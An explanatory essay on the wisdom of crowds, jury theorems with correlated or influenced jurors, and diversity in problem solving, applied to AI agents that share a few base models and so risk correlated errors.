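# Independent judgment and algorithmic monoculture among AI agents

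## What independent judgment means and why crowds need it

Judges' errors are independent when, given the right answer, knowing that one judge is mistaken doesn't help you predict whether another is. This matters for group decisions because a crowd's combined judgment often beats that of its typical member (the "wisdom of crowds"), but only when the members' errors fall in different directions. Under algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, so their errors may fall in the same direction. This has become a practical concern as more people use AI agents, programs that act on their behalf and mostly run on models from a handful of companies.

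The standard example of a wise crowd is a contest at a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton discarded 13 defective cards and ranked the remaining 787. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported that the median guess was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of less than 1%. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) went back to Galton's papers and found small copying errors. The median was 1,208 lb and the weight 1,197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton gave only in a later letter, matched the corrected weight exactly.

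Individual guesses were much less accurate than the average. A quarter of them were at or below 1,162 lb and a quarter at or above 1,236 lb, and their standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) was about 62 lb. The average did well because its error is the average of the individual errors, and errors in opposite directions cancel. A guess 50 lb too high offsets one 50 lb too low. If the errors are independent and lean neither way overall, the typical error of an average of n guesses is the typical error of one guess divided by √n. For Galton's crowd, this is 62/√787, or about 2.2 lb. A perfect hit was therefore partly luck, but a miss of more than 5 lb would have been surprising.

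Galton thought the conditions were favourable because visitors wrote their guesses on cards, "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". But they all looked at the same ox. If its hide had been unusually heavy, nearly everyone might have guessed too high, and combining 787 guesses would not have corrected the shared error.

### The floor under a correlated crowd

A short calculation shows how much a shared error costs. Suppose n judges answer a long run of questions. Each judge's errors average zero over the run and have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). Any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, which runs from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. The covariance of any pair is then ρσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances plus the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

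Var(average) = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]

= (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

= σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term in the last line, (1 − ρ)/n, is the part of the error that varies from judge to judge, and it shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. The first term, ρ, is the part that all the judges share. It doesn't depend on n, so adding more judges doesn't reduce it. With ρ = 0.3, the variance of the average can never fall below 30% of a single judge's variance, which means its typical error can never fall below about 55% of a single judge's.

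The same result can be put as a head count. Setting the variance above equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent judges, and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 judges and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so the effective number of judges is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. The first ten judges already give an effective number of 2.7, so the other 990 add only about 0.6. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ.

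| Error correlation ρ | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between judges' errors, which would be hard to notice in any two judges, limits a crowd of any size to the accuracy of 100 independent judges. If the errors at Plymouth had typically been 62 lb with a correlation of 0.3, the average of all 787 guesses would typically have missed by about 34 lb, compared with about 2 lb for independent errors.

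These results are familiar to people who combine forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such bounds for sources with normally distributed errors and called the upper limits "remarkably low". The formula also applies to answers that are either right or wrong, with p(1 − p) in place of σ², where p is the chance that one agent is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives this version for teams of AI agents. It is exact only if every pair of agents has the same correlation; for a mixed group it is an approximation. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) concludes that while the correlation stays positive, adding agents does not by itself guarantee a more reliable majority vote.

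Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested Galton's argument on language models in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) to 529 estimation questions that call for a rough calculation. They grouped up to thirty copies of one model into a team and averaged the copies' estimates on a logarithmic scale. If the copies' errors had scattered independently around the right answers, a team of thirty would have cut a single copy's error by 74–79%. The median cut was 1.7%. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation ρ of 0.906, which makes thirty copies worth about 1.1 independent judges.

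On any single question in that experiment, the copies behaved like independent draws, in that their deviations from the model's own average answer were essentially uncorrelated. But that average was wrong, and because every copy's answer scattered around it, the copies were nearly useless as a crowd. This is why the definition of independent errors uses deviations from the right answer, not from the group's own average. The models were small by current standards (3 to 72 billion parameters) and ran with their extended reasoning modes switched off, so 0.906 is not an estimate for the best systems of late 2026. Still, greater size within that range did not solve the problem, since for one of the two largest models, a team of thirty did no better than a single copy.

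### Agreement, variety and shared error

People often run independence together with variety of method, or with plain disagreement. The three can come apart.

Judges are independent when an error by one doesn't make an error by another more or less likely. Two independent judges who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), because both are usually right. Frequent agreement is therefore not a sign of trouble unless the judges agree on wrong answers more often than their individual error rates would produce by chance.

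Using different methods can make judgments independent, but doesn't guarantee it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one version, one analyst has studied the accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and a third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three have read the same credit-rating report and built different, detailed arguments on it. The analysts agree unanimously in both versions, but in the second they have only one piece of evidence between them. People who use the same method can also make unrelated errors, as when two surveyors with the same model of tape measure each make their own slips of the hand.

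Bara considers an extra report worthless if it adds no information about the truth beyond what the earlier reports provide. Formally, this means I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where Θ is the truth, Z the extra report, R the earlier reports and I the information that Z adds. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, after the computer-security term for one participant posing as many. In an experiment, Bara had a language-model agent report repeatedly on invented documents and combined the reports as though they were independent. When all the reports drew on a single source, the combined estimate's stated range contained the truth in 94% of cases with 1 report, but in only 26% with 32. Adding real sources while keeping the number of reports fixed corrected the problem.

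Bara also tried the obvious remedy, a filter that looks for near-duplicate reports. Rewording the reports changed the filter's count of separate clusters by about 1.4 on average. Quadrupling the true number of sources changed it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this evidence, reports that look varied can share one origin, and nobody can reliably detect this from the reports alone.

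Disagreement is even weaker evidence. If the guesses at Plymouth had centered on a weight 100 lb too high, with a spread of 62 lb, they would have varied as much as the real guesses did. The spread of a crowd's guesses shows only the part of the error that averaging cancels. The reverse happened in an experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, who let teams of copies see each other's answers and revise them over three rounds. This debate reduced the spread within teams by 93% but did not change the shared error. Raising the temperature setting, which makes the models' output more random, changed team error by about 1% at most.

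### Two ways of losing independence

Judges' errors become linked either through a common cause, such as shared evidence, training or tools, or because the judges influence one another. Jack Treynor, a finance professor, produced linked errors through a common cause in a classroom in the 1980s, and the investor Joel Greenblatt later produced them through influence.

Treynor showed 56 students a jar of beans and asked them to write down how many beans it held. The jar held 850, the average guess was 871, and only one student guessed closer than the average, according to Mind Matters (2020). Treynor then gave students advice meant to help, pointing out the air space at the top of the jar and the material of its walls. *Against the 'Wisdom of Crowds'* (Wei, Wermers and Yao, 2016) reports that the averages after the advice had much larger errors than before. The advice pushed many guesses in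 the same direction, so less of the error cancelled out in the average.

Novel Investor's *Jelly Beans and the Importance of Independent Thinking* recounts Greenblatt's version of the jelly bean experiment. A class of ninth-graders first wrote their guesses on cards, and the average was off by 5 beans. Greenblatt then let them change their guesses, but they had to announce them aloud, and the average fell to roughly half the true number. This is an anecdote about a single class, but it seems fairly clear that the early speakers' errors influenced the later guesses.

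Collecting guesses in sealed envelopes stops people from influencing one another, but it doesn't protect against a common cause of error. Treynor's students could have sat in separate rooms, and the advice would still have misled them.

Treynor's real subject was the stock market, where a share price combines the opinions of many investors, most of whom are wrong about the company to some degree. In *Market Efficiency and the Bean Jar Experiment* (1987), Treynor argued that prices owe their accuracy to "the faulty opinions of a large number of investors who err independently" (quoted in Morningstar's *The Wisdom of Crowds and the Fallibility of Markets*), not to a few determined investors who know they are right. If that is correct, anything that gives investors a shared error distorts the price. Treynor's example was published research that sways many of them together. Greenblatt went further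 and compared the market to the second, spoken round of guesses, because investors hear the same news and each other's views all day. Unlike the bean jar, a market rewards anyone who spots the shared error and bets against it, but this corrects the price only if some traders with enough money do not share the error.

### What AI agents share

A base model is a general-purpose model that a developer has trained on a very large body of data, mostly text, and that others build products on. An AI agent is a base model plus instructions, tools and the ability to act on someone's behalf. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots in that the user sets a goal and the agent works out the means, the agent can call on other AI systems and information tools, and it acts directly, for instance by making payments. The paper also describes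 a supply chain in which a developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it to a particular use, and a user, such as a bank, puts it to work. Two banks can therefore buy from different deployers and still depend on the same developer without having chosen to.

Agents can have a common cause of error at any of five layers. The first and deepest is the base model, including the gaps and habits left by its training data. The second is later training, in which a developer or deployer refines the model for particular tasks or towards answers that people prefer. The third is the instructions. In the estimation experiment, some models ran with two versions of the prompt, and differences between runs, shared by all of a team's members, accounted for up to 11% of the error variance in six models. That is small compared with the model's own contribution, but it came only from wording and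 similar settings.

Tools are another layer, since agents that query the same search engine or credit database will inherit its mistakes. The last layer is incoming information. Agents that retrieve the same web page share its errors even if they are built differently, and one agent can influence another if its output becomes the other's input. Agents can share several of these layers at once. For example, businesses build their own agents with HubSpot's Breeze by filling in fields in ready-made prompt templates, and Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, so two firms with separate Breeze agents may share both instructions and base model.

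*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the best survey of what deployed agents run on, documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose among providers. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, which makes it easy for many agents to use the same tools but doesn't require them to. Staufer and colleagues warn that dependence on a few models creates potential single points of failure, through price changes, outages or a model update that makes safety worse. They also note that it helps evaluators, who have only a handful of models to understand.

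The Agent Index counts products and does not measure how much each is used. Vercel, which runs a gateway that software developers use to call models from many suppliers, has newer figures on use, though only for its own customers. Its *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models handled 32% of the gateway's tokens (the fragments of text that models process and generate) in June 2026 and took 61% of spending. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came third with 22.6% of tokens, less than two points behind Google. These three developers accounted for more than three quarters of the traffic. They were not quite the same three as in the Agent Index, and the ranking changes quickly, with open-weight models rising from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June.

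An earlier edition, Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), reports that high-volume workloads on the gateway used more than 30 different models on average. That variety doesn't necessarily make judgments independent, because a company that sends easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model may use 30 models and still rely on only one for each decision. Correlation depends on whether different companies send the same kind of decision to the same model, which market shares cannot show.

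In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that agents sharing a base model or tools may fail in correlated ways, and that errors can also spread between agents that pass work to one another. They add that evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems "remains limited", though the risk may grow as such systems become more common. The later experiments by Bara and by Fortuna and Bertalanič do not provide that evidence, because both used set questions or invented documents. Measuring ρ in deployed systems would require records of many companies' agents deciding the same cases, along with the right answers.

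## The jury theorem when jurors share evidence or hear each other

Galton's crowd estimated a number. When a question has only two possible answers, people usually combine their judgments by majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result on how well this works. An odd number n of jurors must choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every juror has the same chance p of choosing correctly, with p greater than 1/2, and that the jurors' errors are independent. Under those assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the jury is, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as n grows.

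The effect is large even for mediocre jurors. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time with 3 jurors, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

To see why, let q = 1 − p be the chance that a juror is wrong, and suppose two new jurors join a jury of 2k + 1. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the old jury was split by a single vote. If it had k right votes, one short of a majority, both newcomers must be right to rescue it, which has probability p². If it had k + 1 right votes, both must be wrong to overturn it, which has probability q². The net change in the chance of a correct verdict is

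C(2k+1, k) [pᵏqᵏ⁺¹ × p² − pᵏ⁺¹qᵏ × q²]

= C(2k+1, k) (pq)ᵏ⁺¹ (p − q)

where C(2k+1, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of 2k + 1. This is positive whenever p is greater than q. Going from 1 juror to 3, for example, adds 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which takes the jury from 0.6 to 0.648.

The approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers. The share of right votes settles close to p, with a standard deviation of √(pq/n). For 101 jurors this is about 5 percentage points, so the majority is wrong only if that share falls more than two standard deviations below 60%. When jurors are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. If each is right 40% of the time, a jury of 11 reaches a correct verdict only 25% of the time, and a jury of 101 only 2%.

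Equal ability matters too. A juror who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because the majority is right only 79% of the time. The theorem does, however, extend to more than two answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version by List and Goodin (2001) in which the most popular answer wins. Each voter then only needs to be more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one, which could mean being right well under half the time.

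Independence has always been the theorem's most doubtful assumption. The theorem was little known until Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958, and the philosopher John Rawls soon objected that votes could hardly be independent enough for it to apply.

### A jury with misleading evidence

Jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits. Suppose that in 80% of trials the evidence is sound, and each juror reaches the right verdict with probability 0.7. In the other 20% the evidence is misleading, perhaps because a witness lies convincingly, and each juror is right with probability only 0.2. Within any one trial, the jurors decide without conferring.

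Averaged over all trials, a juror is still right 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two jurors are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.40, compared with 0.36 if their errors were independent. Dividing the difference, 0.04, by the variance of a single vote, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, gives an error correlation ρ of about 0.17. No jury of any size can be right more than 80% of the time, even though this correlation looks modest. A very large jury approaches that limit because it is nearly always right in the 80% of trials where the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong in the 20% where it is misleading.

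A different pattern of difficulty can be worse. Suppose half of all trials are easy, with each juror right 80% of the time, and half are hard, with each juror right 40% of the time. Average competence is again 0.6 and ρ is again 0.17, but the chance of a correct verdict peaks at 63% with five jurors and then falls towards 50%, so a huge jury does worse than one juror chosen at random.

| Jurors | Independent errors | Evidence misleads in 20% of trials | Half of trials are hard |
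|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The last two columns have the same average competence and error correlation, so these two numbers don't determine how well a large jury will do. The effective number of judges, which depends on ρ, describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but it doesn't determine how often that share exceeds one half. To find that, we need to know how often the common cause pushes jurors' competence below one half.

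The problem is also hard to see in small panels. With three jurors, the jury that is misled in 20% of trials is exactly as accurate as an independent one, and with 11 it is about one percentage point less accurate. Extrapolating from panels of that size to hundreds of jurors would give badly wrong results.

A large majority is not always reassuring either. With 1,001 jurors, sound evidence produces a majority of about 70% for the right answer, while misleading evidence produces a majority of about 80% for the wrong one. Someone who knew these figures could find the right answer almost every time by accepting the verdict when the majority is near 70% and reversing it when the majority is near 80%. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Shapley and Grofman (1984) with showing that rules like this, in which extra votes can count against an answer, sometimes beat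 majority voting. But these rules require detailed knowledge of how the errors are correlated, which real juries lack.

### More jurors or more evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, turned this kind of example into a general theorem. In Condorcet's model, the truth affects each juror separately, as though each had a private clue. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes through a shared body of evidence. In their example, we know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". We would naturally conclude that the evidence is highly misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably be wrong too. If the jurors' errors were independent, we could infer nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

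They then separate two probabilities that Condorcet's p combines, the chance that the evidence is not misleading and the chance that a juror interprets it correctly. An ideal observer who sees only the evidence would give it the best possible interpretation, which may still be false, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Each juror matches that interpretation with a probability greater than 1/2, whatever the evidence is. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority matches the ideal interpretation approaches 1, but the chance that the majority is right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

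So better jurors don't raise the ceiling on the group's accuracy. In the example where 20% of trials have misleading evidence, jurors who read it perfectly would all vote the same way and be right 80% of the time. One such juror would be as accurate as an unlimited number of ordinary ones. When the evidence is misleading, a more skilful juror is more likely to reach the wrong conclusion.

Dietrich and List also work out how confident a court can be after a verdict. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and each juror has a 60% chance of reading the evidence correctly. If the evidence never misled, a unanimous "guilty" vote by 12 jurors would make guilt 99% probable. If the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or not, the same vote makes guilt only 89% probable, and no number of unanimous jurors can raise it above 90%. A court that required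 95% confidence could therefore never convict, even with the unanimous jury of ten million that Dietrich and List use as an example.

More evidence raises the maximum accuracy that juries can reach. Suppose three large juries each examine a separate body of evidence, and each body independently has a 20% chance of being misleading. Each jury is right 80% of the time, and a majority of the three verdicts is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). This is the same formula as for three independent jurors, with bodies of evidence in place of people.

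How the votes are grouped can then matter. If one of the three juries contains 80% of all the jurors, counting every vote equally lets that jury decide the outcome, and accuracy falls to 80%. Counting one verdict per jury keeps it at 90%. Pivato credits Owen (1986) with the argument that an indirect vote, like an electoral college, can beat a direct one when votes are correlated within groups. Boland, Proschan and Tong showed in 1989 that the direct vote is better if all votes are independent. For AI agents that share base models, this is a reason to count models as well as agents, though two base models may have learned from the same data.

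Separate evidence is easiest to get where people can produce it, for instance by having several chemists run their own tests on a liquid. Even then, a common cause may affect all the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the liquid's acidity might spoil every test.

### Which independence assumption is defensible

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, trace the problem to a conflict between Condorcet's two main assumptions. Jurors' errors can be correlated through shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or the heat in the courtroom. If one holds these fixed, it is reasonable to treat the errors of jurors who vote secretly as independent, because one juror's mistake no longer reveals anything about the circumstances the others face. But Condorcet's conclusion then requires the implausible assumption that each juror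 is better than a coin toss in every set of circumstances, including trials with a convincing liar in the witness box.

Averaging over circumstances instead makes it plausible that jurors are right more than half the time, but their errors are then correlated. In the example above, competence averaged over all trials is 0.6, with a correlation of 0.17. Within misleading trials, the correlation is zero but competence is 0.2. No description of that jury satisfies both of Condorcet's assumptions.

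Dietrich and Spiekermann still assume that jurors are independent given the common causes, but they weaken the assumption about competence. They require only that a juror's chance of being right exceeds 1/2 by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, circumstances in which jurors are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as those in which they are right 30% of the time. On this assumption, a larger jury is at least as reliable as a smaller one. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

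The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The jury that is misled in 20% of trials does not satisfy it, since its competence is sometimes 0.2 and never 0.8, but it still improves with size. The jury for which half of all trials are hard doesn't satisfy it either, and it gets worse beyond five members. So whether larger groups are more reliable depends on how often and how badly circumstances mislead people, which somebody has to check in each setting.

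In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the infallibility of huge groups "an artifact of unjustified premises". They regard the claim that larger groups are more reliable as a better formal version of the wisdom of crowds. This seems right, and it is also a reply to those who reject all jury theorems because infallibility is too good to be true.

### How much correlation a jury can absorb

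Some kinds of dependence do less damage than shared evidence, and others do more. In a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), each juror copies an opinion leader with probability c and otherwise votes independently. Suppose the leader and the jurors are all right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, a juror votes correctly only by not copying and then being right, which has probability (1 − c)p. A large jury can overrule a mistaken leader only if this exceeds 1/2, which means

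c < 1 − 1/(2p)

For p = 0.6, the limit is 1/6. If jurors copy the leader 15% of the time, a large enough jury is almost always right. If they copy 20% of the time, a large jury makes every mistake the leader makes and is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single juror. The correlation between two jurors' errors in this model is c², so a correlation of 0.04 is enough to eliminate the benefit of voting.

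Deference can help if the leader knows more than the followers. Five independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority verdict 68% of the time. If each juror instead copies a leader half the time, and that leader is right 90% of the time, the verdict is correct about 86% of the time. The verdict improves because each juror is right more often, but as the jury grows, its accuracy levels off at the leader's own 90%. Estlund (1994) showed more generally that opinion leaders can improve majority decisions under certain conditions.

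Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, asked how small the average correlation must be to guarantee that a majority beats a single juror, whatever the source of the correlation. For a large jury of equally able members, the answer is

ρ < ((p − 1/2)/p)²

The bound comes from a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, under which a quantity with variance V falls a distance d or more below its average with probability at most V/(V + d²). Here the quantity is the share of right votes. For a large jury, its variance is ρp(1 − p), and it must fall by d = p − 1/2 before the majority is wrong. The bound follows from requiring the maximum probability of this to be below 1 − p, the probability that a single juror errs.

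With p = 0.6, the highest permitted correlation is only 0.028. It rises to 0.08 for p = 0.7 and 0.20 for p = 0.9, so more accurate jurors can tolerate much more dependence. This bound equals the square of the limit on copying in the opinion-leader model, so no one can improve on it without knowing more about how the errors are related. A jury that exceeds the bound may still do well. At ρ = 0.17, the jury misled in 20% of trials easily beats a single juror, but the jury that finds half of all trials hard does not.

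These results concern a fixed level of correlation. Pivato asks when a growing group of correlated voters still becomes almost certain to find the right answer, and extends Ladha's work to many voting rules besides simple majority. Mainly, the average covariance between voters' errors must shrink towards zero as the group grows, though individual pairs may remain strongly correlated. Each voter's expected vote must also point to the truth, and the average variance of the votes must not grow as fast as the group.

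This can happen when people influence only those close to them. Suppose a million voters each have an error correlation of 0.5 with 100 acquaintances and none with anyone else. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.00005, and the million voters are worth roughly 19,600 independent ones. Pivato shows that even networks with a few extremely well-connected people can meet the condition, provided the average number of connections grows more slowly than the population. Correlation may also extend beyond direct acquaintances if it fades fast enough with distance. In a network where each further step reaches twice as many people as the last, the correlation must more than halve with each step.

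The condition fails when a common cause influences everyone, as with readers of the same newspaper or AI agents built on the same base model. Pivato admits that opinions in real societies may be more correlated than the models allow, since people seek out others who already agree with them and a few media companies supply much of the news. Systematic biases in human reasoning can also make a voter's expected vote wrong.

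### Jurors who hear each other

Conversation makes jurors' errors more alike, but it doesn't always make the verdict less accurate. Suppose three jurors each hold an independent clue that points to the truth 60% of the time. If they each vote on their own clue, the majority is right 65% of the time. If they first share their clues and each then votes with the majority of the clues, each juror and the jury as a whole are right 65% of the time. The correlation between their errors has risen from 0 to 1, but the jury is just as accurate because the verdict still depends on all three clues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that deliberation gives jurors more common sources but also tends to raise their competence by giving each of them more information.

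An informational cascade occurs when people see each other's choices but not the clues behind them, and so stop using their own clues. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the theory. Suppose people choose one after another, each with a private clue that is right 60% of the time, and follow their own clue when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two choose the same answer, the third can infer that both of their clues pointed to it. Two clues outweigh one, so the third person should choose that answer too, whatever their own clue suggests. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice and so is in the same position, as is everyone after. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. A cascade therefore settles on the right answer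 with probability 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%, however many people follow. A secret ballot of 101 people with equally reliable private clues would be right 98% of the time. The cascade leaves nearly all the private information unused, even though nobody in it is irrational or wants to conform.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested a milder form of influence in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the country's population density. Each student answered each question five times in a row and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, students saw nothing, their group's average answer, or every member's answers, depending on the condition.

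The first answers were widely scattered. The average guess for population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, against a true figure of 184, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which reduces the pull of very large guesses, was 132, so the researchers measured error and spread on a logarithmic scale. When students could see others' answers, the spread narrowed substantially over the five rounds and the students became more confident, but the group's collective error did not reliably fall. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it, so the range would have misled an outsider who used it as a guide.

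A simple model of discussion by DeGroot (1974), which Pivato also uses, shows how opinions can converge without becoming more accurate. After talking, person i holds a weighted average of everyone's original estimates, where dᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to person j and each person's weights add up to 1. Adding up the weights that everyone gives to j yields j's total influence, dⱼ. With n people and original estimates vⱼ, the new group average is

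(1/n)(d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + … + dₙvₙ)

If everyone has a total influence of 1, this is the original average. People's estimates move closer together, but the collective error doesn't change. But if 1,000 people each give a popular commentator a weight of 0.3, that person's error makes up 30% of the group's estimate, and adding another 1,000 followers doesn't reduce that share. Pivato proves that if there is a fixed limit on anyone's total influence, this kind of discussion cannot lead a large group to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have found the right one. The proof doesn't account for anything people might learn from each other's reasons.

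Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) argued that influence can improve a group's average answer. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, they recruited 1,360 people online and divided them into groups of 40 to answer estimation questions. Participants gave a first answer alone and then revised it twice. In decentralized groups, each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer. In centralized groups, one person was connected to everyone else. People in control groups saw no one else's answers.

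In the decentralized groups, the average estimate became more accurate even as individual estimates grew more alike, because people whose first answers were closer to the truth tended to revise them less. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 110 and 170, for an average of 140. If the better guesser moves a tenth of the way towards the other and the worse guesser moves halfway, their new guesses are 116 and 140, and the average falls to 128. In the centralized groups, the average moved towards the central person's first answer, which made it more or less accurate depending on where that answer lay.

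This result qualifies the one from Zurich but doesn't overturn it. Students who saw all their group's answers were also in a decentralized arrangement, so the theory would predict some improvement, but a small improvement could easily go unnoticed in groups of 12. Becker and colleagues' mechanism depends on better-informed people being more stubborn, which may not be true of all people or questions. If confidence goes with rank or fluency instead, the same process will move the average away from the truth. The mechanism also requires some members to be better informed than others. Copies of one language model are not, which may be why debate left their shared error unchanged in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment.

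## Whether diverse groups beat groups of the best performers

If copies of one model make a poor crowd, the obvious remedy is to combine judges who differ. But different judges are seldom equally good, so a group chosen for variety may contain worse ones. When a group averages its guesses, a simple identity relates the two:

(crowd's error)² = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses

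Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 105 and 120. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. Their mean guess is 105, and the squared distances of the guesses from it are 225, 0 and 225, which average 150. The mean guess misses the truth by 5, so its squared error is 25, which equals 175 − 150.

The identity holds for any set of guesses. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the crowd's mean plus the difference between that mean and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the crowd gives the variance of the guesses plus the crowd's squared error. The cross term averages to zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

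Since a variance can't be negative, the crowd is never less accurate than its average member. But more variety doesn't always make the crowd more accurate, because it can also raise the average individual error. If the third person guesses 150 instead of 120, the variance rises from 150 to 650 and the average individual error rises from 175 to 875, so the crowd's squared error grows from 25 to 225. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses that ability and diversity play unequal roles here. No amount of diversity guarantees a good answer, whereas a crowd whose members all guess exactly right is perfect without any diversity.

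Diversity helps if accuracy stays fixed. For n judges whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the expected variance of the guesses is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n), so among equally accurate judges, a wider spread of guesses means less correlated errors. It is harder to say whether diversity is worth having when it reduces accuracy.

### Searching a ring of numbers

Hong and Page (2004) make the best-known argument that diversity can be worth some loss of individual ability, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organization that tests 1,000 capable applicants and must choose between hiring the 20 top scorers and hiring 20 at random. The group solves a problem together rather than averaging guesses, so members can build on each other's partial solutions. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that diversity helps in problem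 solving because a combination of tools can achieve more than the same tools used separately.

Hong and Page's problem solvers are simple search rules, called searchers here to avoid confusion with AI agents. Searchers look for a high value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which it tries in a fixed order.

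For example, a searcher with steps 1, 4 and 11 might start at point 194 on a smaller ring with 200 points. It first checks point 195. If the value there is no higher, it stays at 194 and checks point 198, four points ahead. If that value is higher, it moves to 198 and then checks 11 points ahead, which is point 9 because the ring wraps around. It keeps cycling through its steps until none of them leads to a higher value.

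Each searcher uses three different steps chosen in order from 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible searchers. Hong and Page scored each one by the average value it reached from all 2,000 starting points, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten drawn at random. In each group, the first searcher continues until it can't find an improvement, the second starts from there, and so on. After the last one, the first tries again, and the group stops only when no member can find an improvement.

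In a typical run, the best searcher scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually and the ten random ones 85.6. Working as groups, though, the ten best reached 93.2 and the random ten reached 94.7. The averages over 50 runs were similar:

| Group size | Longest possible step | Best performers | Random searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
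| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random group's lead shrank when the groups grew to 20 members, because a larger group of top scorers is more varied. The lead widened when steps could be as long as 20, which raises the number of possible searchers to 6,840. Choosing searchers at random also lowered the group's average skill only slightly, since even the worst searcher scored only three points less than the best.

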